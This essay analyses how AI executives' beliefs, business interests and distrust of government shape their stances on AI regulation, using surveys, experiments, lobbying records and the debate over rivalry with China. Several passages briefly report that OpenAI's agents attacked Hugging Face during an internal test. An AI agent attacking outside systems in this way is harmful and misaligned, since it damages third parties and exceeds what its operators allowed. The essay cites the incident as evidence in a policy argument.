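After Amodei published his September essay, critics argued that leading laboratories were trying to shape the rules in their own favor. According to Huang and Isaac, Aidan Gomez of Cohere complained that a few dominant companies wanted to set safety standards worldwide and bend competition law. David Sacks wrote that demanding preferred rules in return for not building superintelligence would look like blackmail. Others questioned whether Anthropic was too close to METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits Amodei had mentioned as possible evaluators. The venture investor Bill Gurley said the laboratories should neither write the rules nor know the people who enforce them.

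Companies can also gain an advantage by getting their existing practices written into law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites research on how dominant companies build their internal processes into standards, which puts competitors with differently designed systems at a disadvantage. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company then avoids new spending, while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic may have supported SB 53 for this reason.

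Several of these critics also have something to gain. Cohere competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gurley invests in technology companies. Neither side is disinterested, though the critics' interests don't make their argument wrong.

#### Exemptions for small companies

One reply is that the proposed laws exempt small companies. Anthropic's June framework, for example, would exempt companies that earn less than $500 million a year from AI, unless they spend very heavily on research. This largely addresses the concern about a start-up with $20 million in revenue.

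An exemption for companies below a revenue threshold doesn't help a newcomer that grows past it. A company whose revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million could suddenly face the full cost of compliance. A cost of $5 million a year would hardly matter, but if testing, security and legal work cost $50 million, the company would spend almost 10% of its revenue on compliance and might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger competitor. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties over several years.

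The research spending threshold also covers well-funded laboratories that do not yet earn much, which are the newcomers most likely to threaten Anthropic. Including them makes sense for safety, because a model can be dangerous before it is profitable. But it would also protect Anthropic's position, so the provision is weak evidence about the company's motives.

Large AI companies might also accept exemptions for small companies to get a law passed, rather than out of public spirit. Stigler noted that small companies often have more influence under regulation than in an open market, because politicians respond to them. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

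#### Rules that bind their supporters

Companies can profit from rules that bind them, as some airlines did under the Civil Aeronautics Board. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore benefit from the rules they ask for, even though they would have to obey them. Whether they would benefit depends on how much a rule would burden them compared with their competitors. Having to obey a rule is weak evidence against self-interest if the rule requires a company to publish a safety plan it has already written, and stronger evidence if the rule lets the government block the company's next model.

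Companies' positions on SB 1047 are better evidence against the critics. The bill covered only very expensive models, so it would have spared most start-ups. If the leading companies had mainly wanted regulation to keep competitors out, some of them should have welcomed the bill. But OpenAI opposed it, and even Anthropic supported it only cautiously.

In most of the interviews Wei and colleagues conducted, experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought developers weren't trying to create barriers to competition because their products were not yet commercially successful. That explanation is less convincing now than in early 2024, when the interviews took place, because the leading laboratories now earn billions of dollars.

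In that study, capture means industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest, so a company can capture policy by blocking a good law as well as by promoting a bad one. By this definition, Leading the Future's funders could be guilty of capture as easily as Anthropic could. Most of the experts did not think capture had already happened in the United States.

### What companies say in public and ask for in private

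If companies asked for weaker rules in private than in public, this would suggest their public support was partly insincere. Wei and colleagues write that many companies do this, but they base the claim on press reports rather than their own measurements.

Lobbying records can't settle the question, because they list the subjects that lobbyists discussed but not which side they took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and again outspent OpenAI. The subjects it lobbied on included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, but a company could list "AI safety standards" whether it wanted to strengthen or weaken them. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier also warns that it is hard to draw confident conclusions from these disclosures.

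Lobbying spending shows which companies can reach the most officials. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all registered federal lobbyists, had reported working on AI issues. Most of them represented corporate interests.

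Two recent studies examine companies' influence more directly. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to find out whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, a tactic called information capture. Companies cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. This is evidence against information capture through public comments, but companies may supply more material in private meetings, which the study did not cover.

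Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a much more critical conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* reports that they found 249 cases that fit patterns of capture in 100 news stories published around four global AI events between 2023 and 2025. News stories are more likely to cover dramatic lobbying than routine advice, so we can't tell from this count how common capture is. The count also includes techniques associated with capture, whether or not they changed a policy.

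None of these studies compares what each company says in public with what it asks for in private. Anthropic's leaked draft bill allows one such comparison. The bill was weaker than what Amodei had asked for in public, which fits the suspicion that companies lobby for weaker rules in private, although a wish to win Republican votes could also explain it.

### When belief and interest predict different positions

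Many executives' positions can't tell us whether belief or interest matters more. Huang has little fear of AI and sells chips, so both predict that he will oppose export limits. Andreessen is similar, since he dismisses existential risk and invests in start-ups. The four cases below are more useful, because the predictions differ:

| Case | Position that the leader's concern predicts | Position that the company's income predicts | Position taken |
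|---|---|---|---|
| Musk on SB 1047 (2024) | Support | Opposition | Support |
| OpenAI on SB 1047 (2024) | Support | Opposition | Opposition |
| Amodei on a compulsory wait between models (2026) | Support | Opposition | Support |
| Nadella on outside evaluators (2026) | Little interest | Mild support | Support, without asking for a law |

Musk's support for SB 1047 is the best-known case. The bill would probably have covered xAI, a young company, and would have cost it a larger share of its income than it cost Google. But xAI was also trying to catch up with OpenAI, with which Musk had a long-running quarrel. A law that slowed every large laboratory might have helped xAI more than it hurt. His support is therefore moderate evidence that his fear of AI affected his position.

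Amodei's proposed wait after each large gain in capability is harder to explain as an attempt to burden small competitors, since a leading company would have to wait early and often. But if every laboratory had to wait after the same kind of gain, the leaders might keep their lead while spending less to defend it. Anthropic's decision to postpone its own training run is better evidence that concern about AI matters, because that decision did not require competitors to wait.

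OpenAI opposed SB 1047 a year after Altman warned that AI could cause human extinction, which suggests that business interests influenced its position. But if the company sincerely preferred federal rules, its opposition would be consistent with concern about AI's risks.

Commercial interests more easily explain why some of the less alarmed leaders accept audits. Microsoft sells AI to other businesses, which will want evidence that it is safe. Zuckerberg calls independent evaluators good practice but doesn't want to make them compulsory. Mint reports that he expects trust and alignment to be what "will differentiate agents and models". If he is right, a good audit result would help Meta attract customers, and keeping audits voluntary would let the company choose the evaluator and decide what to publish.

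## Views of government, markets and rivalry with China

An executive may oppose a rule on AI because of a general view of government and markets rather than a view about AI. The best evidence that technology executives share such a general view is a February 2017 survey, conducted more than five years before ChatGPT was released. Most of the founders who answered wanted higher taxes on the rich, but they disliked regulation almost as much as Republican donors did.

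### What technology founders thought in 2017

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, randomly selected people whom Crunchbase, a database of people in the technology industry, listed as founders or chief executives in 2013. They used some of them for trial surveys. After registering their predictions, they contacted another 4,245 and received 691 responses (16%). They excluded 88 respondents who were neither American citizens nor residents, leaving about 600. The typical respondent was a millionaire who had founded and still ran a company with about 100 employees.

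In the same week, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors, including many from the top 1%, and 1,636 members of the public. Everyone chose which of four statements came closest to their view:

| View | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and redistribute | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Don't regulate tightly, but redistribute | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
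| Regulate tightly, but don't redistribute | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Do neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

No other group had a majority that wanted redistribution without tight regulation. The last column covers only about 70 people, so its figures are rough.

Founders were about as liberal as Democratic donors on social issues, with 96% supporting same-sex marriage and 82% supporting gun control. On redistribution, 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. But 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. On a 0-to-1 index of support for regulation, founders scored 0.15 points below ordinary Republicans and within 0.05 points of Republican donors.

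Most of these founders accepted a government that taxes and spends a lot, as long as it doesn't closely control how companies operate. They were not libertarians, since only 24% said they would like to live in a society whose government provides nothing but defence and policing, compared with 44% of ordinary Democrats.

The regulation index mainly covers employment, taxi services and new products such as drones and self-driving cars. Someone who wants to make it easier to fire workers could still want strict tests for a technology that might kill millions of people, so the index is only a rough guide to what these founders would have thought of the AI bills of the 2020s.

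### Disposition and self-interest

Founders have an interest in weak unions and few rules on internet companies, but Broockman and colleagues think self-interest only partly explains founders' views. They argue that people who already admire markets and entrepreneurs are more likely to go into the technology industry, and that this outlook makes them wary of regulation in general.

To test whether founders were defending a principle or just their own industry, the researchers asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Most ordinary Democrats (61%) and Republicans (58%) thought the florists' practice was unfair. Technology founders have no obvious stake in the price of flowers,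 so they probably have more faith in markets than other people.

Founders were also almost as likely to want less influence for public-sector unions (72%) as for private-sector ones (76%), although private-sector unions affect their companies more. Broockman and Malhotra (*America’s tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians*, Good Authority, 2017) add that many founders supported taxes they would have to pay, which is hard to explain by financial self-interest.

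In March 2018, the researchers gave the same questions to students at Stanford University, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. Among computer science students, 57% wanted redistribution without tight regulation, almost the same share as among founders, compared with 39% of biology students. This suggests that part of the founders' view develops before they have a company to protect. But the computer science students may have been thinking of their future careers, and their views on unions resembled those of other Democrats.

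Another experiment supports the theory less well. The researchers asked people to rate from 1 to 4 their agreement that government regulation "does more harm than good", and varied which industry the statement named. Founders averaged about 2.9 for technology but only 2.1 for finance. Ordinary Democrats averaged 2.8 and 2.4, so they objected to regulating finance more than founders did. The experiment does show that founders' dislike of regulation depended on the industry, but self-interest needn't explain this, since the gap between the two ratings was as large among Democratic donors.

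In a separate comparison, founders were more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance and oil and gas. The difference was small, at 0.08 points on a scale from 0 to 1, and was almost the same for three technology products. Disposition therefore probably matters, but the study doesn't show how much. Broockman and colleagues say they can't establish what caused the founders' views.

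In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Ferenstein thinks these views make sense in light of founders' "radical optimism in the future". He reports that 80% of founders would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but slowed growth. His interpretation is plausible, and he had also talked to dozens of founders. But the theory would need evidence that the more optimistic founders in the sample were more opposed to regulation, and he does not show this.

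The founders' party loyalties may well have changed since 2017, when 75% of them had supported Hillary Clinton and 9% Donald Trump. Several prominent executives later supported Trump. A proposed minimum income tax on billionaires led Marc Andreessen to switch sides, according to a *New York Times* report cited in an encyclopedia article about his essay *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. That reason doesn't fit the view that founders welcome higher taxes, though he is only one person.

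Views of regulation may have changed too, because the dangers executives now discuss are much greater than those of drones or taxi apps. The heads of frontier laboratories also differ greatly from the typical respondent, whose company had about 100 employees. If Amodei and Altman did share other founders' instincts, their requests for regulation would be more striking, because they would be acting against those instincts.

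### How distrust changes what a rule seems worth

In 2017, more founders disagreed than agreed that the government generally does a good job of running social programmes for the poor. Someone with such doubts about government will also expect less from a law on AI.

Suppose a rule would remove 40% of the danger from AI if a competent regulator enforced it, but would increase the danger by 5% if the regulator was slow or captured. Someone who thinks the regulator has a 50% chance of being competent expects the rule to remove 17.5% of the danger, while someone who puts that chance at 5% expects the rule to increase the danger by almost 3%.

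In this example, the rule makes things worse on average if the chance of a competent regulator is below about 11%. Someone who believed the chance was lower than that would oppose the rule no matter how much they feared AI.

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, expresses a strong form of this distrust. Fortune (2023) found that he mentions regulation only once, when he names "regulatory capture" as an enemy along with corruption, monopolies and cartels. A forum post titled *Marc Andreessen* reproduces more of the list, which also includes central planning and bureaucracy. Someone who sees government this way will expect little from an AI regulator.

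But Andreessen also thinks that the danger is exaggerated and that delay would do enormous harm. According to 404 Media, he describes "existential risk" as one of the names for a long campaign to demoralise society, and argues that impeding AI "is a form of murder". All three beliefs lead him to oppose regulation, so we can't tell from the manifesto which matters most to him.

His claim about murder also depends on the other two beliefs. If AI could cure diseases, delaying it would lead to deaths, but a rule that reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. The delay would have to cause more deaths than that to outweigh the benefit. So his argument holds only if the danger is very small or rules would barely reduce it.

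Amodei shares some of Andreessen's doubts about regulators but reaches a different conclusion. In his June essay, Amodei accepted the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He also described how a fixed list of requirements in Anthropic's own safety policy could lead the company to devote 95% of its compliance work to things that hardly matter. This was one reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047.

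By 2026 he wanted binding rules anyway, but he tried to limit the harm a bad regulator could do. His plan lets the regulator block models only over the four catastrophic risks and adds safeguards against political favouritism.

Amodei is much more suspicious of regulators when they deal with AI's benefits. He worries that drug regulators will delay new cures, and wants them to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. So an executive's trust in government can depend on what they want it to do.

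### Whether customers and courts are enough

Huang and Zuckerberg doubt that AI needs much new regulation, partly because companies already have to answer to customers and courts. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that billions of people would use AI agents only if they trusted them, so by the time they did, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

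Customers can punish a company whose agent loses their files or spends their money badly, but they can't judge a model before its release. Harm can happen before then, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Some harms also fall on people who aren't customers, and a criminal who used an agent to attack a hospital might be satisfied with it. Wide use doesn't prove that a product is safe either, as the history of cigarettes shows.

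Zuckerberg also relies on competition between AI systems. By analogy, he says a court case would be unfair if only one side had a superintelligent lawyer, but the courts would be fairer if everyone had one. The analogy works only if defence is about as easy as attack, which is more plausible for cybersecurity than for biological weapons.

Zuckerberg admits he is less certain about biology. He points out that biological attacks have been possible for decades but have been rare, and says he would adjust his strategy if harmful examples emerged. He also thinks governments should limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials. Waiting for examples makes sense if the early ones are likely to be small, but it could be disastrous if the first attack killed a million people.

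Liability covers harm to people who aren't customers, so it fills one of these gaps. But the objection to Sacks's argument applies here too, since a company can't pay more than it is worth. For example, a company worth $100 billion might have a model with a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A safeguard that halved that chance would save society an expected $10 billion. It would save the company an expected $1 billion, because the company can lose at most $100 billion.

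If the safeguard cost $3 billion, a company that cared only about money would not pay for it, even though the benefit to society would be more than three times the cost. The threat of a ruinous court award would give the company only a tenth of the incentive it should have to be careful, or a twentieth if victims had a 50% chance of proving their case.

Governments could reduce the problem by making AI companies buy liability insurance, since insurers would charge more to cover dangerous models. But insurers can also go bankrupt, and compulsory insurance would itself be a new rule.

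It is unclear how well existing law works, even for harms that a company could afford to pay for. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin have proposed a bill that would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring liability claims when a system causes harm, according to Business Standard. An executive who really believes liability is enough has good reason to support such a bill. Opposing both new safety rules and clearer liability would suggest that the executive simply wanted fewer legal duties.

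### Why fear of China supports opposite policies

Many executives worry that China could overtake the United States in AI, but they disagree about what to do about it. Suppose the United States is L months ahead. A policy that delays American laboratories by d months and Chinese ones by s months changes the lead to L − d + s. Someone who wants to protect the lead can therefore:

- keep d small, by opposing domestic rules that delay American models;
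- increase s, through limits on chip exports or better protection against theft;
- keep s about equal to d, through a treaty that slows down both countries.

If the United States leads China in AI by seven months, a domestic rule that delays American companies by three months cuts the lead to four. Export controls that delay China by three months would restore it to seven. So one executive can cite China as a reason to reject a slowdown, while another who is just as worried about China can want both a slowdown and export controls.

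Fear of China is a poor reason to oppose rules that barely delay the training of models, such as requirements to publish a safety plan or protect whistleblowers. The argument about rivalry with China applies mainly to the sixth and seventh rungs of the ladder, where the government can hold back a model or slow its development.

#### How much of its lead the United States would lose

An American slowdown might also delay China, because Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. They can train their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work.

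If American laboratories held back each new model for six more months, Chinese laboratories would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the real gap might not shrink. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would reduce the United States' lead, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect them to eliminate it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project also expects a US slowdown to slow China.

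These estimates are uncertain because nobody has observed what China would do without new American models to follow. Chinese companies might also learn about new methods through leaks or spying before American companies release anything. Still, the estimates weaken the claim that any American delay gives China the same amount of time to catch up.

It is also unclear how much a short Chinese lead would matter. Amodei has compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Even if he is right, we can't infer much from the comparison about a gap of a few months. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Military power also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard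 asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant.

#### Four executives compared

Zuckerberg and Amodei have explained their views on China in long essays. For Nadella and Wang, the table relies on Business Standard's guide, and a dash means the guide lists no position.

| Executive | Delays to American models | Response to rivalry with China |
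|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Warns against policies that cause even a month's delay | Keep chip export controls, build infrastructure faster and spread American models widely |
| Satya Nadella | Backs "deliberate pacing" | – |
| Alexandr Wang | – | Deterrence between states |
| Dario Amodei | Wants compulsory testing and slower progress | Tighten export controls and build a coalition of democracies |

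Amodei sees export controls as a way to make a slowdown safer. The coalition he proposes would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries, but he hopes the whole world will eventually join. The Indian Express reports that he also wants measures against unauthorised distillation and stronger protection against model theft. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports a longer American lead for similar reasons, because it would allow more time to manage risks and give the United States more influence in negotiations. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

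Wang's preference for deterrence also depends on the assumption that rivalry with China is dangerous. Nadella's public reasons for pacing have little to do with China, so a shrinking American lead might not change his mind.

Zuckerberg and Amodei both think the United States should keep its controls on chip exports. Huang, whose company sells the chips, opposes the controls. President Trump's position is less consistent. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", but his administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Amodei doesn't accept spreading American technology around the world as a reason for such sales, because he thinks AI matters far more to military power than ordinary trade goods do.

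Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about distillation. Zuckerberg defends it because he thinks people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. He also thinks competitors copy innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is very valuable. Such fast copying partly undermines his case against delays, because competitors will find it harder to copy a model before its maker releases it.

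Instead of a compulsory review, Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of their models, along with engineers to help fix weaknesses in important computer systems. This could improve cybersecurity with little delay, but it would not let the government block a model that was too dangerous to release.

The proposal also fits awkwardly with his fear of concentrated power. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss, and he lists government tyranny among the dangers of AI. Yet his plan would give the government access to the most powerful models before the public gets it. He presumably thinks this is less dangerous than letting officials decide what everyone else may use.

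Zuckerberg opposes delay, but in the Meta essay he accepts that taking more time to deal with new risks may be safer if American laboratories extend their lead by more than a few months. Amodei also thinks the size of the lead limits how far the United States can slow down. Better evidence about the lead could therefore bring them closer on how long a delay would be acceptable, but they would probably still disagree about whether the government should be able to impose one.

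## Whether interests and dislike of regulation shape beliefs about risk

Mark Zuckerberg has long played down the dangers of AI, and he opposes new laws on it. He may oppose the laws because he sees little danger, or he may see little danger because he dislikes the laws or because Meta would lose money if the warnings were true. If dislike of regulation or financial interest shapes many executives' beliefs about risk, concern about AI would still be correlated with support for regulation, but persuading an executive that AI is dangerous might not change which rules the executive wants.

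### How belief and policy could match without one causing the other

At least four processes could produce such a match:

- Solution aversion means doubting that a problem is real because one dislikes the remedy proposed for it. An executive who distrusts regulators hears that AI is dangerous and that governments must therefore control it, and looks harder for flaws in the first claim.
- Reasoning that favours one's income is similar, but the motive is money. The head of a chip company would lose sales if laboratories had to slow down, so arguments against slowing down may seem more convincing than they are.
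- Selection occurs because people choose which companies to start. Someone who fears AI may found a laboratory to build it more safely, and the laboratory then hires safety staff and writes safety plans. A law requiring such plans would cost it less than it cost its competitors. The founder's fear and the company's support for the law would go together even if the company supported the law only for commercial reasons.
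- Statements made for effect need not reflect any belief. An executive who has already decided to fight a bill can call the danger exaggerated, and one who wants the bill can stress the danger.

Solution aversion and self-interested reasoning change what an executive believes. An executive can also make statements for effect without any change in belief, and public remarks alone are rarely enough to distinguish the two.

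### Experiments on solution aversion

The term comes from *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014), which tested the idea in four studies on environmental problems and crime. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the climate change experiment, in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century and then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming. Some participants evaluated government regulation, such as a carbon tax, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, for example through new green technology.

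Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats' belief did not depend on which policy they read about.

Liberals reacted similarly when they disliked the remedy. In an experiment on violent break-ins, participants read a proposal to either loosen or tighten gun laws. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposal was to loosen the laws.

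These results are good evidence that the effect exists but weak evidence of its size, because each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. If half the participants in a 120-person experiment were Republicans, about 30 of them would have read each version, and the 33-point gap would have a margin of error of about 23 points. Some Republicans may also have rejected the temperature figure to protest against a carbon tax, without doubting the figure itself. The experiment can't distinguish such protests from changes in belief.

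There seems to be no direct replication. In the nearest study, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) retested three highly cited ways of communicating about climate change on 3,216 people and found little sign that they persuade anyone. The team, which included Campbell, then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between the parties. The study tested climate messages in general, so it doesn't refute solution aversion, but it suggests that the true effect is much smaller than 33 points.

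Solution aversion could also explain some of the link that surveys find between beliefs and policy views. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change accounted for about 40% of the variation in support for climate policies among Republicans, and 15% among Democrats. They acknowledged that opposing the policies might have made people less likely to believe in climate change. The surveys in which people who saw AI as a risk wanted stricter rules have the same weakness, since none of them changed people's beliefs to test whether their policy views changed too.

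If technology executives resemble the founders surveyed in 2017, most of them dislike regulation. Solution aversion would then lead them as a group to underestimate the danger of AI, so it can't explain why some executives are so worried. It would also make the less worried executives more willing to admit a danger when companies can deal with it without government. Huang and Zuckerberg both accept that a company should hold back a product it can't control, which fits this prediction. But their position fits equally well with a belief that companies can manage the danger themselves.

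### What managers thought after reading about AI regulation

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, ran an experiment that comes closer to the question about AI. In August 2019, they surveyed 1,245 American managers in healthcare, transport and retail, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. Each manager read a short text about AI. The version for the control group of 241 managers mentioned bias, safety, privacy and transparency but not regulation. The other managers read about one of four kinds of rules:

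- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made companies disclose how they use AI and how it affects safety, bias and privacy;
- the approach of the agency that oversees the manager's industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare;
- existing law, under which a company may be liable for using AI negligently;
- California's data privacy law.

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, and how important they considered five ethical issues when adopting it. The average number of processes was 3.4. The table shows how each text changed the answers compared with the control group. Changes in the importance of safety are in approximate standard deviations.

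| Text about | Planned uses of AI | Importance of safety and accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | −0.55 | +0.24 |
| Industry's own agency | −0.39 (could be chance) | +0.30 |
| Existing law | −0.62 | +0.25 |
| Data privacy law | −0.44 | +0.19 |

The text about the Algorithmic Accountability Act reduced planned uses of AI by about 16%. All four texts made managers rate safety as more important, and some of the texts did the same for privacy or transparency. None had a clear effect on how important managers rated layoffs and other labour issues.

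Overall, reading about regulation made the managers more concerned about AI, the opposite of what we would expect if solution aversion had dominated. The one exception was in retail, where the text about the Algorithmic Accountability Act made managers rate privacy as less important. Lee and colleagues suggest that this could be an anomaly, or that clear rules had reassured the managers. Solution aversion could also explain it, but a single result among so many comparisons is weak evidence for it.

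The main result is also weaker evidence against solution aversion than it first appears. The managers rated how important safety was when adopting AI, so a manager who had just been reminded of lawsuits might rate it higher without thinking accidents were more likely. Campbell and Kay's participants evaluated a proposed policy, whereas many of these managers read about laws that already existed or would soon take effect. People may find it easier to deny a problem when the remedy is only a proposal. All four effects on safety were also measured against the same control group of 241 managers. If that group happened to care unusually little about safety, every text would seem to have raised concern.

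Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, the researchers' summary of the published version, notes that the study measured what managers intended to do, not what they did. It adds that the combination of more ethical concern and less adoption was stronger at smaller companies.

The managers worked for companies that buy AI, and a law that made these companies use less of it would usually not threaten their whole business. A frontier laboratory or chip maker has much more to lose, so its executives have a stronger motive to deny the danger. The experiment still shows that learning about regulation doesn't automatically make business people dismiss a technology's risks.

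### Sam Altman's changes of position

The timing of changes in an executive's views can also help show what drives those views. If an executive becomes more worried after new evidence appears, while the company's interests stay the same, the evidence is the likely cause. A change that follows a new commercial or political situation is more suspicious. Altman is a useful case because he has talked about the danger since before OpenAI existed and has changed his position several times. Most of the statements below up to 2024 come from Lovely's collection.

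| Date | On the danger | On government rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Would "aggressively support all regulation", in an e-mail that a lawsuit by Musk attributes to him |
| 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us"; signs the statement on extinction | Asks Congress for an agency to license powerful models |
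| 2024 | Human-level AI will "matter much less" than people think | OpenAI opposes SB 1047 |
| 2025 | Shares a company post about "potentially catastrophic" risks | Tells senators that compulsory approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership |
| September 2026 | Agrees on the need to pace frontier development | Calls for US regulation and a compact with China |

When Altman published his essay in February 2015, OpenAI's formal founding was almost a year away and he had no AI product to sell, so commercial interest explains the essay's warning about AI less well than it explains any of his later statements. He also gave a reason for ranking AI as the greater threat, which was that an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. By June, while he was helping to found OpenAI, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world"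 but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime.

By the time Altman asked Congress for licensing in May 2023, the evidence, his interests and the politics had all changed. ChatGPT had shown how quickly AI was improving. It had also given OpenAI a lead that licensing might protect from new competitors, and members of Congress were asking what they should do. Altman's fear was consistent with what he had written in 2015, but he expressed it differently to different audiences. In January he had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but when senators asked him a similar question under oath in May, he did not mention extinction.

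The licensing proposal was also narrower than it sounded. According to a blog post by the software company Humanloop, which removed the content at OpenAI's request, Altman thought existing models were not dangerous and regulating them would be a big mistake. In November 2023, he said that current models were fine and that even the next couple of generations probably wouldn't need "heavy regulation". He had also threatened to take OpenAI out of the European Union if the rules there became too onerous, though he soon withdrew the threat. Someone who feared only much more powerful models could sincerely hold all these positions, but the positions also meant little or no regulation of the models OpenAI was selling.

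Altman's tone softened between late 2023 and the end of 2024. In a September 2024 essay, the only risk he named was the effect on jobs. Evidence could explain part of this change, since millions of people had used ChatGPT without a catastrophe. But this was weak evidence about superintelligence, the technology he had warned of in 2015. OpenAI was also getting closer to making a profit and had more to lose from strict rules, so its commercial interests had changed more than the evidence had. Its contract with Microsoft gave it another reason to declare that human-level AI had arrived, because Microsoft would then lose access to OpenAI's technology. That declaration would be easier to make if people expected the arrival of human-level AI to be undramatic.

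Dario Amodei became more upbeat in public at about the same time. In October 2024, he published a 14,000-word essay on AI's benefits, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". His stated estimate of the risk hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so he had probably changed what he emphasized more than how much he feared AI. The same may be true of Altman, but he never gave a comparable series of estimates.

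Politics best explains Altman's testimony in 2025. Two years earlier, he had asked for licences, but now he warned against compulsory approval, which would have worked in much the same way. AI had become more capable since then and his company still described the risks as potentially catastrophic, so reduced danger is an unlikely reason for the change. But the new administration was hostile to AI rules, and many in Congress were more concerned about competition with China. OpenAI also had more income at stake. Altman might have sincerely concluded that approval would be slow and help China, but that would mean he had changed his view of regulation rather than his view of AI.

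His shift in September 2026 is harder to attribute to politics in Washington, since President Trump opposed a slowdown. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier was new evidence of risk. It also changed OpenAI's interests, because it made the company more exposed to lawsuits and gave its leaders a reason to look responsible. Both the evidence and these interests could explain the shift, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

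Forecasts about a rival country can be as useful in policy arguments as warnings of extinction, and they can also change. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. By November he was reportedly saying that the United States was falling behind. New Chinese models may have changed his mind, but he also has close ties to the defence industry and wants the United States to win the race.

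### The attack on Hugging Face

All technology executives could learn at around the same time that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack is a rough test of who changes their mind. Altman began to say that AI development might have to slow down. Amodei cited the attack when he called for pacing, but it can't explain why he had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Huang, Zuckerberg and Sacks continued to oppose new restrictions.

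The executives who didn't change their position may still have taken the evidence into account. Suppose two executives agree that such an attack is four times as likely if advanced AI is very hard to control as if control is fairly easy. Before the attack, one puts the chance that control is very hard at 10%, and the other puts it at 1%. If both update correctly, the first will now put it at about 31% and the second at about 4%. The first might reasonably start asking for new rules, while the second might still see no need for them.

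The two might also disagree about how informative the attack was. Someone who thinks of AI as a product will tend to see the attack as an engineering failure that better containment can fix. We therefore can't tell from the attack who was reasoning honestly unless we know what each executive expected beforehand. We would learn more if executives said in advance which kinds of incident would change their minds.

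### Whether warnings of extinction are marketing

Some critics think that AI executives talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, or to win rules that hold back their competitors. In Axios' 2023 *Expert survey*, 56% of 216 computer science professors at leading American universities considered AI executives somewhat or extremely disingenuous in their calls for regulation. The professors were not generally hostile to AI, since 72% were optimistic about where it would end up.

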